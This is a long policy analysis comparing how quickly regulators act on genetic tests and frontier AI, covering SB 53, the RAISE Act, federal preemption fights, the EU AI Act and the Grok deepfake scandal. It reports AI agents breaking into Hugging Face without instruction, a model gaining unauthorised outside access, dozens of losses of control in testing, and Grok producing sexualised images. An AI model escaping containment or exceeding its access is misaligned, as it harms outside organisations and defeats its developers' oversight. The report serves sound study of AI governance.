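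A German law also cannot easily stop a foreign website from mailing a kit to a customer in Germany. *Regulation of Internet-based Genetic Testing*, an article on Australia's difficulties with the same problem, notes that many online tests come from the United States. Germans therefore depend partly on the FDA for protection, although they cannot legally buy at home the kind of risk report that the FDA has considered safe enough for Americans since 2017. The Scripps findings suggest that, for the average customer, Germany has neither prevented much harm nor given up much benefit.

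### The three times

The table counts time from November 2007, by which time 23andMe and deCODE had begun selling tests. The second column covers rules on whether tests are sound, and the third covers rules on what companies may do with genetic data.

| Measure | United States, soundness of tests | United States, genetic privacy | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to first action | 5 months (New York) | About 13.5 years for a law on consumer testing companies (Utah) | 2 years and 2 months |
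| Time to full coverage | 6 years for 23andMe's health reports; not reached for tests that a doctor orders | Not reached after 19 years | 2 years and 2 months for medical tests |
| Time to revision | 14 months for the FDA's rules on risk reports; more than 26 years for its hands-off policy, and unfinished | Too early to measure | No major revision since 2010 |

The long revision time is measured from the advisory committee's report in 2000. A few states, including Alaska and Illinois, had general genetic privacy laws before 2007, so some Americans were covered before Utah acted. Measuring from 2003, when diet tests like those GAO bought went on sale in America, would add more than four years to the first two rows without changing the order of the rows.

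New York's five months is among the shortest times to a first action in any of these cases, but its letters were mainly about permits. The FDA had been discussing with 23andMe since 2009 how to show that the company's tests worked, but did not order it to stop selling them until November 2013. A ranking based only on time to first action would miss this delay and place the United States well ahead of Germany.

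## Frontier AI in the United States: state laws and the fight over preemption

When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, no American regulator was responsible for checking whether the most capable AI models were safe. Only general laws, such as those against deceptive business practices, applied to them. By contrast, the FDA had believed it could regulate genetic tests, though it seldom did.

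The federal government nevertheless took the first binding step. In October 2023 President Biden issued an executive order requiring companies that trained the largest models to report their safety tests to the Commerce Department, and by late January 2024 the department was demanding these reports under the Defense Production Act of 1950. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. He could end the reporting requirement on his own because Congress had never written it into a statute. Since then, every binding American rule aimed at the safety of frontier models has come from a state.

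### Colorado's act, which never took effect

Colorado passed the first broad state AI law in May 2024. It covered AI systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a home, so it affected frontier models only when someone used them for such decisions. The law required developers and the businesses using these systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination.

Governor Jared Polis signed the act with misgivings and asked legislators to revise it before it was due to take effect in February 2026. They postponed the effective date to June 30, 2026. Then Elon Musk's company xAI and the federal Justice Department sued. On May 14, before any court had ruled, Polis signed a replacement that relies mainly on giving people notice. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) complained that it removed "many important safety and testing requirements", according to Broadband Breakfast's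 *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

Colorado acted early, signing its law about 18 months after ChatGPT's release. But the original act never protected anyone, and legislators replaced it without learning whether it worked. The lawsuits may have sped up the replacement, though Polis had wanted changes from the start.

### California's second attempt

In 2024, California's legislators passed a much stricter bill on frontier models, SB 1047. It would have required developers to have outside audits and a way to shut their models down, and could have made them liable for catastrophic harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it because he thought it applied a blanket restriction to every use of frontier AI and did not suit the pace of technical change (Tran, 2025, *Governing Frontier AI*).

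Newsom then appointed a group of experts, who recommended "targeted interventions" in June 2025. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, had introduced a new bill, SB 53, that January, according to AGORA's legal database entry *California SB 53* (2025), and he revised it to follow the experts' report more closely. Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, a year to the day after vetoing SB 1047. He had also vetoed a crypto licensing bill and signed a similar one about a year later, but SB 53 was far weaker than SB 1047. It dropped the mandatory audits, the limits on releasing dangerous models and the dedicated regulatory board, according to Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026).

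### What the state laws require

SB 53 covers companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, but most of its duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger developers must each publish a framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, for example by helping to build weapons of mass destruction or escaping its developer's control.

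A large developer must review its framework every year and publish any changes within 30 days, according to the AI Safety Newsletter's *California’s SB-53 Passes the Legislature*. It must publish a report on each new frontier model, including its risk assessment results, and may not lie about catastrophic risks. Employees who warn the authorities about such risks have legal protection. Every three months, the company must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of the risks from using its models internally.

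According to Brookings, companies must report "critical safety incidents" to the same office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent threat to the public. The attorney general enforces the law through civil penalties. Neither the office nor the attorney general can block a model's release for being too dangerous.

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, before California passed SB 53. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it only in December, after legislators agreed to bring it close to California's law. MultiState (2025), a firm that tracks state legislation, had pointed out that aligning the two would help answer complaints about a patchwork of state laws.

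| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Companies with the main duties | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | The same |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours for an imminent threat | 72 hours |
| Who receives the reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Who enforces the law | Attorney general | Attorney general |
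| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| In force from | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 |

Illinois became the third state to pass a frontier AI law, SB 315, in 2026. A company with good lawyers can probably comply with all three laws by meeting the shortest deadline and including everything on the longest list of required contents. This is easier than complying with state data breach laws, because Massachusetts forbids some of what California requires.

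### Federal attempts to stop the states

In 2025 Republicans in Congress tried to bar states from regulating AI for ten years. They offered no federal safety rules, although Congress usually replaces the state technology laws it displaces. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove the ban.

President Trump then tried to limit state AI laws without Congress. On December 11, 2025, he signed Executive Order 14365, which directed the Justice Department to create a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. States whose AI laws the administration considered "onerous" would also lose access to part of a federal broadband fund. The order did not and could not cancel any state law, because federal law can displace state law only through the Constitution, a statute or treaty, or an agency using power that Congress gave it. A court had struck down the FCC's attempt to stop states from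 adopting net neutrality rules because Congress had not given the agency that power.

On March 20, 2026, the White House sent Congress a legislative framework seeking a "minimally burdensome national standard". EPIC called it light on protection. On July 1, the FTC voted 2–0 to seek comments on a policy statement about AI accuracy. The statement's theory came from the December order, which argued that a state law forcing a company to alter truthful output makes the company deceive its customers, which federal law forbids. The FTC's draft treated a law like Colorado's as "impliedly preempted" wherever it conflicted with the federal scheme, although Colorado had replaced its law seven weeks earlier.

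EPIC replied that the FTC had no authority to preempt state law. In late November the statement was still a proposal, and neither the FTC's theory nor the task force had led to a court ruling against a state AI law. So far, the federal campaign has affected the states politically and financially. A legislator in a small state may well decide that a bill is not worth risking a federal lawsuit and the loss of broadband money.

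### The bills in Congress

On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the draft would have barred states for three years from enforcing laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, while still letting them regulate how people use the models. It would have displaced a California law requiring companies to publish summaries of their training data. According to a document from Trahan's office, it would also have "federalized" the frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois.

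Unlike the ten-year ban, this draft offered federal standards in exchange for preemption. It borrowed California's $500 million threshold and its definition of catastrophic risk, then added penalties of up to $1 million a day. It also required audits twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). California had given up a version of that requirement after the veto. State attorneys general would have helped enforce the federal standards. As with New York's stablecoin guidance, Congress could work from a rule that a state had already written.

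House Democrats still rejected the draft within hours, and the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported opposition from industry, civil society and labour groups. Brad Carson, who runs the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, said the draft would turn the current floor on state legislation into a federal ceiling. His group had already begun advertising against preemption in Trahan's home state.

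Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on July 23. Its duties, including outside audits and incident reports, vary with the size of the developer (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). The bill would bar states from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: disclosing risks, third-party audits and reporting incidents. States would keep their general laws, their protections for minors and their rules for people who use AI, but they have done most of their work on frontier safety in the three barred areas. By mid-September, eleven AI bills had cleared committee and none had reached the House floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

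On November 19, after Democrats won the House, Trahan proposed changing the FRONTIER Act's preemption to floor preemption, which would leave stricter state laws in force. The new House, which meets in January 2027, will probably start from this version.

Floor preemption is harder to apply to reporting duties than to limits on interest rates or pollution, where the stricter number is obvious. If federal law required a detailed technical report within 15 days and a state required a short summary within three, it would be unclear which rule was more protective. If courts settled such questions case by case, companies could wait years to find out which rules they have to follow.

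The bill also has to pass the Senate, where most legislation needs 60 votes, and get past a president who has spent a year trying to weaken state laws. A Democratic House makes a ban on state rules without a federal replacement much less likely, but it does not make a federal frontier law likely soon. Congress still has not passed a general breach notification law, more than twenty years after holding hearings on the subject.

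### A test of the system: the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, agents running on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, during one of OpenAI's internal tests. No human had told them to, and at least one of the OpenAI models was not yet on sale. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16 without knowing whose agents were responsible, and OpenAI said on July 21 that they were its own.

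State incident reporting laws may not have covered this break-in, though they exist for events like it. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) compares the laws in California, New York and Illinois and finds that all three define a critical safety incident in the same words. A California Assembly committee analysis lists the first three of the four kinds of incident, which all require actual harm: theft of or tampering with a model that causes death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, and a loss of control that causes death or injury. The break-in caused no known injuries.

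The fourth kind covers a model that deceives its developer to evade control or monitoring. The deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke it and show a materially higher catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena thought the break-in might meet some of these conditions but probably not all. The agents may have been using every available means to finish their task without hiding anything. The risk condition was the hardest to meet because the damage was so far from mass injury. Even when a company must report, it has to provide little more than the date and a brief summary.

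The drafting is also circular, as Arnold and Llerena pointed out. Officials want reports to learn whether an incident shows a growing danger, but a company has to report an incident only if it already shows one. New York and Illinois copied this flaw when they aligned their laws with California's to avoid a patchwork. If either state had written a broader definition, OpenAI might have had to report to that state once its law was in force, and the other two could have compared results.

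The states' general laws turned out to be more useful. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) reported that by August 13, more than a dozen state attorneys general had asked OpenAI to preserve documents about the incident. Park, of the news site Forkast, identified them as a coalition of fifteen Republicans led by Iowa's Brenna Bird. The group did not include California, New York or Illinois, so its members were relying on laws not written for frontier AI. Every state has a consumer protection law, and Alabama's ends with a catch-all clause on "unconscionable" and deceptive conduct. Wilf-Townsend, a Georgetown scholar, told MLex (2026) that such laws are "most flexible" in the hands of state attorneys general, because they need not tie a case to a specific customer.

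California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced a formal investigation in September and served a subpoena on OpenAI on September 30, about eleven weeks after Hugging Face's disclosure. The subpoena was the first step in the states' response with clear legal force. Bonta sued on November 16, four months after the disclosure.

The lawsuit relies on two laws much older than SB 53, California's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance law. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous without proper oversight, misled the public about its safeguards, and missed or ignored earlier signs that its agents had left the test environment. It also alleges that OpenAI answered the subpoenas largely with public information and redacted messages. OpenAI had told the Attorney General's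 Office of more than 80 losses of control during testing but had publicly disclosed only 27, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit singled the company out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He said OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards since July (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). If so, penalising OpenAI more than its rivals could lead them to disclose less. No court has yet ruled on either side's account.

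Bonta is asking for $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants. If a court counted each of the 80 incidents as one violation by each defendant, the total would be $400,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. Courts can also count violations by the number of people a company misled, which would make the total far larger. Bonta's more important requests are for a court order changing how OpenAI tests its models and the surrender of any profits from the alleged violations. But lawsuits take time. The FTC's case against AT&T over slowed connections took five years to settle.

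### What the federal government did

The White House said within a few days that it was monitoring the incident (Revell, 2026, *White House monitoring after OpenAI models escaped containment*). Trump had signed an executive order in early June setting up voluntary reviews of new frontier models. Officials finished the testing framework in August but had not published it by September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). On September 10, Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, opened an inquiry into OpenAI's conduct (Kapko, 2026, *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*). A senator's inquiry can embarrass a company and help lead to new legislation, but it doesn't change the company's legal obligations.

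The small Commerce Department centre that assesses new AI models was the body best placed to investigate. By November it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) adds that officials had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to the White House, which raised concerns about its independence. The centre also has no power to compel a company to do anything.

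This comparison favours the states, but partly because the federal government had chosen not to regulate. It shows how a system of many regulators behaves when the central one does not act, but leaves open how quickly a federal agency with a mandate, inspectors and subpoena power would have reacted.

### The best case for the states

Supporters of state regulation argue that the alternative has been no regulation. Biden's reporting order was a working requirement for a year and ended with a change of president. Congress has passed no general AI safety law in the four years since ChatGPT's release. Carson said state lawmakers were a "backstop for tech accountability" during two decades of congressional inaction, and the records on breach notification and mortgage lending support that description.

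Officials from both parties have acted against OpenAI. After the break-in, Republican attorneys general wrote to the company first, and then Bonta, a Democrat, sued. Florida's Republican attorney general had already filed what his office's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* describes as the first state suit against the company, over ChatGPT's alleged harm to users. At least eight states had sued OpenAI over its chatbot before Bonta did. This adds another argument for fragmented authority, because no single election could have stopped all of these officials from acting, whereas one election did end the federal reporting duty.

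California also has unusual leverage over frontier AI because there are few developers and most of the leading ones have their headquarters there. Its laws can therefore affect nearly the whole American industry from their first day. Unlike a breach law, which protects the residents of the state that passed it, SB 53 regulates what developers do and publish, and anyone in the country can read what they publish.

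### The best case for a federal rule

The usual objection to state AI laws is the cost of compliance. Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* reports that 38 states passed more than 100 AI-related laws in a single year, and that companies such as Meta, OpenAI and Google warned of the burden. The largest developers also have to comply with the EU's AI Act. Frontier safety laws add little to this burden, though, because most of the state laws deal with consumer protection or bias. The three frontier laws resemble each other and apply to companies with more than half a billion dollars in revenue. Anthropic, which already published safety documents similar to those SB 53 requires, supported the law. But it said it would prefer a consistent federal approach, according to the United States Studies Centre, an Australian institute.

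The stronger objection is that states may lack the expertise to judge the risks. California's reports on catastrophic risk go to an office that mainly handles disasters such as earthquakes and wildfires. Arnold and Llerena, who favour stricter reporting, conceded that states often lack the resources, expertise and political legitimacy to handle national security. They also found that some state laws restrict the sharing of company reports on internal AI use. A state official could therefore receive the first sign of a dangerous model and be unable to pass it to the federal specialists who would understand it. Thierer had made a similar point about classified intelligence to Congress in 2025.

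Federal control would help only if the federal government had such specialists and let them work, and by November 2026 it was in a poor position to claim that it did. The case for a central regulator in principle is still much stronger than the case for the existing one. A single national office could hire from a small pool of experts for whom fifty states would otherwise compete, and OpenAI would have found it harder to stonewall an agency with the power to halt its tests.

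Conflicting duties are still mostly a future problem, but some disputes have started. xAI sued in December 2025 to block California's training-data law, arguing that it destroys trade secrets, according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). SB 53 reduces the risk of conflict with federal law by letting California accept compliance with a federal rule in place of its own, even if Congress does not displace the state law. Tran describes this as a new form of cooperative federalism. It gives companies most of the benefit of a single standard and still protects the public while Congress decides.

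That is the main objection to the ten-year ban and the December order, neither of which contained a safety rule to replace state laws. When the OCC exempted national banks from state mortgage laws in 2004 without adopting equally strict rules, the banks' loan terms got worse. The June draft and the FRONTIER Act are better because they would replace the state laws they preempt with federal rules. However, they would write the details of AI safety rules into statute, which Congress is slow to amend. The June draft's expiry date partly addresses this, since after three years Congress would have to reconsider the rules or let the states regulate again.

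### The three times so far

The clock starts in November 2022, when ChatGPT became available to the public.

| Measure | States | Federal government |
|---|---|---|
| Time to first action | 3 years and 1 month (California) | 14 months for the reporting order |
| Time to full coverage | 3 years and 1 month for disclosure by large developers; not reached for limits on dangerous models | Not reached after 4 years |
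| Time to revision | 2 years for Colorado's act, before it took effect; more than 4 months for the definition of an incident, and unfinished | No replacement in the nearly 2 years since the reporting order ended |

The states' first time would be shorter if it counted laws about the use of chatbots, since a Utah law requiring some businesses to disclose that customers are dealing with AI took effect in May 2024. The states' time to full coverage rests on the generous assumption that SB 53 covers the whole country because its disclosures are public. Only California can enforce the law, and it requires companies to describe their precautions but not to take any particular ones.

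SB 53 could still be revised faster than the older state laws were, because it requires the California Department of Technology to recommend updates every year, beginning by January 1, 2027. California's breach law had no such review, and it took about twenty years to get a fixed deadline. An obvious place for the department to start is SB 53's definition of an incident, which the Hugging Face break-in showed to be flawed. The legislature can change that definition in its 2027 session without waiting for Illinois, New York or Congress.

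## Frontier AI in Europe: one EU office and Britain's sector regulators

The European Union has a single office with binding power over the companies that develop frontier AI, something Congress has repeatedly failed to create. The European Commission's AI Office can demand a developer's documents, test its models and, in the worst case, take them off the market in 27 countries. Britain instead decided in 2023 to leave AI to its existing regulators. When ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, neither had a rule in force for general-purpose models, but the EU was already negotiating a bill.

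### How the EU's bill caught up

The Commission proposed the AI Act on April 21, 2021. The bill sorted AI systems by their intended use. It banned a few uses, put heavy duties on "high-risk" ones such as hiring and border control, and left most others alone. A general-purpose model has no single use, so it didn't fit this scheme, and its developer could have supplied a thousand companies with almost no obligations to the public.

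The Council, which represents the member states' governments, took its position six days after ChatGPT's release. It wanted some high-risk duties to apply to general-purpose systems but left the details to a later Commission act. The European Parliament went further in June 2023 and proposed direct duties on model developers. That November, France, Germany and Italy argued for self-regulation instead. France's Mistral and Germany's Aleph Alpha were start-ups that hoped to compete with the American labs.

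In December 2023, negotiators settled on two tiers of rules. Every developer of a general-purpose model must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Developers of models that may pose "systemic risk" must also test them, reduce the risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The law presumes systemic risk for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

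The EU benefited here from being slow. Its bill was 19 months old when ChatGPT came out, and legislators could still amend it. If they had passed it within a year, the law would have placed no duties on the developers of the most capable models, and the Commission would have had to propose another.

The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) entered into force on August 1, 2024 and applies in stages. Its bans began in February 2025, and its duties on general-purpose models began on August 2, 2025, five months before California's SB 53 took effect. But the AI Office could not enforce those duties until August 2, 2026, so developers could ignore them for a year without risking a fine. Developers of models already on sale in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

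### A code that can change without a new law

The act states the duties on developers in broad terms and leaves the detail to a code of practice. Independent experts began drafting the code in autumn 2024, with comments from about a thousand companies, academics and campaign groups. They published it on July 10, 2025, ten weeks after the legal deadline and three weeks before the duties began. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. A developer that doesn't sign must still comply with the act and show its compliance in some other way.

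Incident reporting shows why this arrangement could help with the pacing problem. The American state laws require a report mainly when someone has already suffered harm, and three legislatures would have to vote to change that definition. The EU code asks developers to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days. If five days proved too long, the AI Office could organise a revision without Parliament or the Council reopening the act. The Commission can also change the computing threshold on its own, unless Parliament or the Council objects.

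A revision may not be quick, though. The first version took more than nine months, and a developer that dislikes a new version can decline to sign it. Because the code depends on signatures, the companies also have a strong say in what it contains.

### What the simplification package postponed

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the act, a change its *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) called a simplification. The rules for high-risk uses were due to start on August 2, 2026, but Parliament and the Council moved the start to December 2, 2027 for uses such as employment and education, and to August 2028 for AI built into products such as lifts and toys. According to the Commission's *EU agrees to simplify AI rules to boost innovation* (2026), the extra time should ensure that technical standards are ready before the rules apply.

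National governments were not ready either. Only eight member states had named a contact point for supervising AI by March 2026, according to a European Parliament briefing cited in 高 (2026), *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article for the Chinese business news service Yicai. The deadline had been August 2025.

The package came into force on July 27, 2026, six days before the high-risk rules would have applied. It delayed those rules, which need 27 sets of authorities, by at least 16 months. The AI Office alone oversees the handful of frontier developers, and their duties and the start of its powers stayed on schedule. But the high-risk rules also cover far more companies, so they would have been harder to start on time under any arrangement.

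The delay does not count as a revision in the sense used here. Legislators had no evidence about how the high-risk rules worked, because nobody had yet had to follow them.

### The first enforcement, by Italy and then by the AI Office

A national regulator took the first binding European action against a frontier AI company, before the AI Office existed. On March 31, 2023, four months after ChatGPT's release, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data. OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from Italy and restored it four weeks later with an age check for Italian users and a form that let people across Europe object to the use of their data in training. One of the EU's 27 national authorities had changed the product, partly for users across Europe, under a privacy law written before such chatbots existed. The order did not address dangerous capabilities,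 which privacy law does not cover.

In July 2026, agents running on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations the same summer. The AI Office made its first formal requests for information on August 24, three weeks after it gained its powers, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer who represents developers. OpenAI and Anthropic were among the recipients, according to a Euronews report relayed in The Next Web (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged these insufficient.

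The office was quicker than California, whose attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI on September 30. The office made its first formal requests within six weeks of Hugging Face's disclosure, although it had no power to make any for the first two and a half weeks. It also has stronger sanctions. It can fine a developer 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is greater (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, said in September that it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). By early December, California had sued, but the office had announced no fine or recall.

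Two weaknesses could still undo this lead. The first is that the act exempts research and testing done before a model goes on the market, and at least one of the OpenAI models in the break-in was not yet on sale. Lawyers told Euronews that this exemption puts such tests outside the office's authority. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, so a court may have to decide whether a laboratory test that escapes onto the internet counts as real-world testing.

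The other weakness is a small staff. The unit that evaluates models had 36 people when enforcement began, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). Brando Benifei, who steered the act through Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company's blog post, as 高 reported. The code's five-day reporting rule had apparently not produced an earlier warning, even though OpenAI had signed the code.

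### Britain's choice

In a March 2023 white paper, the British government argued that a single AI law would quickly become outdated and hold back useful products, and that regulators who already understood medicines, banking or broadcasting could best judge AI in those fields. It gave these regulators five principles to apply, covering safety, transparency, fairness, accountability and people's right to challenge a decision. It gave them no new powers and put off deciding whether to require them by law to take account of the principles.

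Four of Britain's regulators coordinate through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum. The regulators of competition, data protection and communications founded it in 2020, and the FCA joined a year later. In 2024 the forum opened a hub where a company whose product fell under several regulators could ask one question and get one informal answer. The hub addressed a problem caused by overlapping authority, but the forum cannot make rules or decide which member must act.

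The regulators have used their existing powers, sometimes quickly. In October 2023 the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, told the social media company Snap that it might have to stop offering its new chatbot in Britain. The ICO thought Snap had not properly assessed the risks to children's privacy. Snap redid the assessment, and the ICO closed the case in May 2024. The competition regulator, by contrast, spent 15 months considering whether to review Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and concluded in March 2025 that it had no power to do so.

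All these powers depend on how somebody uses AI or on what data goes into it. No British regulator had a duty to check whether a developer's model could help someone build a weapon or might escape the developer's control. This regulatory gap, like the one that left FTX's customers unprotected, exists because Britain regulates by sector and a frontier model belongs to no sector.

Britain's AI Security Institute, founded in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, tests leading models for dangerous capabilities, often before release. Developers give it access voluntarily, and it cannot demand a model, publish a binding standard or delay a launch. British officials may therefore know more about a new model than the EU's 36 evaluators but be able to respond only by talking to the company.

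Labour's 2024 election manifesto promised binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models, and the new government repeated the promise in weaker terms that July. By the end of 2025 it had not published a bill. British newspapers reported that ministers wanted to avoid a clash with the Trump administration. Britain had one central government with a large majority, so fragmented authority did not cause the delay.

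### One incident, many regulators

In late December 2025, users of Elon Musk's social network X found that Grok, xAI's built-in chatbot, would undress people in photographs on request and post the result. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about 23,000 sexualised images of children in eleven days. Regulators around the world faced the same product and the same harm from nearly the same date, so of these cases, this one allows the cleanest comparison of their speed.

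| Date in 2026 | Action |
|---|---|
| January 2 | India orders X to remove unlawful images and report back within 72 hours |
| January 5 | Britain's Ofcom gives X until January 9 to explain itself |
| January 8 | The European Commission orders X to keep its documents about Grok |
| January 9 | X limits Grok's image tools on the network to paying subscribers |
| January 10 and 11 | Indonesia, then Malaysia, block Grok |
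| January 12 | Ofcom opens a formal investigation |
| January 14 | California's attorney general opens an investigation; X says Grok will no longer edit photos of real people into revealing clothing |
| January 16 | California orders xAI to stop creating and distributing the images |
| January 23 | Malaysia lifts its block |
| January 26 | The European Commission opens a formal investigation |
| February 1 | Indonesia lifts its block, with conditions |
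| February 3 | The ICO opens an investigation; French prosecutors search X's Paris office |

X at first blamed its users, warning that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face consequences, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). Within two weeks X had changed the product twice.

Indonesia and Malaysia cut off access first, mainly because their governments can order a service blocked with little procedure. Ofcom would need a court order, and Ofcom (2026) explained that the law sets a high bar because blocking a site restricts freedom of expression. A government can also use quick blocking powers against lawful speech. An advocate of many regulators can fairly reply that Britain did not need such powers itself, since the early blocks put pressure on X while Ofcom followed its slower process.

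### Did the product change everywhere?

Some of the changes applied worldwide and others varied by country. The January 9 subscriber limit applied everywhere, as did the January 14 rule against editing photos of real people into bikinis and similar clothing. That rule covered the Grok account on X and included paying subscribers. But X said it would block people from generating such images of real people only where the images were illegal. The same restrictions did not at first cover the separate Grok app and website, and journalists who tried the chatbot later in January could still get sexualised images of real people.

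The first movers alone cannot take credit for the worldwide changes. Between January 9 and 14, X faced two blocked markets, a formal British case that could cost it 10 percent of its worldwide revenue, a Californian investigation and calls for Apple and Google to drop its apps. Only the company knows which of these mattered. Indonesia and Malaysia clearly did get undertakings from X before they restored access. Customers elsewhere gained protection because the company chose to extend it, as in the ChoicePoint case.

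### What the investigations produced

The investigations took far longer than the blocks. Ofcom's official case page, *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), showed the case still open on October 14, nine months after it began, with no provisional finding. Ofcom had discovered that some age-restricted pornography on X was visible to accounts that had not proved their age, and X fixed this immediately. Ofcom then paused the child-safety part of the case to concentrate on illegal content.

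Ofcom also could not act against the company that made Grok. The Online Safety Act of 2023 covers services on which users share content with each other, search engines and sites that publish pornography. Grok's account on X comes under the act because X users share content with each other. The standalone chatbot mostly does not, because its users interact with a machine rather than with each other. In February Ofcom said that it therefore could not investigate the creation of illegal images by the standalone service.

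Here Britain's dispersed system did provide a backup. The ICO's powers depend on whether personal data is involved, not on the type of service, and a photograph of a real person is personal data. Its investigation covers both X and xAI, and both the development and the use of Grok. Creating such images, or asking for them, also became a criminal offence on February 6. Parliament had passed the offence the previous year, and ministers brought it into force after the outcry.

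The European Commission missed an early chance to look into Grok. X must assess the risks of its service every year and report them to the Commission. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, found that none of X's three reports had mentioned Grok as a risk, and that one had rated the spread of child abuse material a "low risk item". The Commission had the power to question these reports and could have noticed before the harm began that they left out Grok. Its case was still undecided on December 3. The Commission's first decision against X under the same law, a €120 million fine in December 2025, had taken almost two years.

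Vergnolle asks whether the EU needs new AI rules when it has not enforced the old ones. The point is strong for Grok on X, but it is weaker for most "nudifier" services, because the older law puts its heaviest duties on the largest platforms and these services are small websites that do nothing else.

### A new ban within eleven months

The Commission's simplification package did not originally ban such services. Parliament and the Council both added a ban in March 2026, two months after the outcry, and agreed on the final text in May. The ban has applied since December 2. Violators risk fines of up to €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover, according to Tech Policy Press' *EU Lawmakers Move to Ban AI Nudifiers But Enforcement Remains Unclear*. The EU went from a scandal to a binding rule in 27 countries in eleven months, faster than any state-by-state process in these cases. As with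 general-purpose models, it was lucky to have a bill open at the time.

The ban had little visible effect on its first day. Mantzarlis (2026), in *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today*, reported that nine of the ten most-visited nudifier sites were still available in Germany and Italy that morning. EU users had visited the ten sites 6.3 million times in October. The reporters tested ten sites with a computer-generated photo to avoid harming a real person. None rejected the photo because of its content, and six produced a nude image for free. The law protects identifiable people, so the test does not prove that the sites broke it, but most seemed to rely on a box that users tick to confirm consent.

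The AI Office enforces the ban for systems built into the largest platforms, such as Grok on X, and for systems whose provider also made the underlying model, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). National authorities enforce it for all other systems, including most of the nudifier websites, just as they enforce the EU's drone rules. In late November, 81 members of Parliament warned that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still had no proper framework for enforcing the ban, as The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026) reported.

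### The three times

The clock for frontier models starts in November 2022, and the clock for Grok's images in late December 2025.

| Measure | EU, frontier models | Britain, frontier models | Grok's images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to first action | 4 months (Italy); 2 years and 8 months for duties on developers | No binding rule on developers by the end of 2025 | Under 3 weeks (Indonesia) |
| Time to full coverage | 2 years and 8 months for new models, 4 years and 8 months for older ones | Not reached | 11 months in the EU; not reached worldwide |
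| Time to revision | Too early to measure | No rule to revise | 11 months for the EU's ban |

If the EU's coverage is counted from the day the AI Office could enforce the duties, the EU took 3 years and 8 months to cover new models, and its coverage began seven months after California's law. Counting India's order of January 2 would shorten the time to the first action on Grok to about a week, but that order mainly concerned removing images that users had already posted, whereas Indonesia's block stopped people there from using the tool.

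## How far the earlier cases carry over to frontier AI

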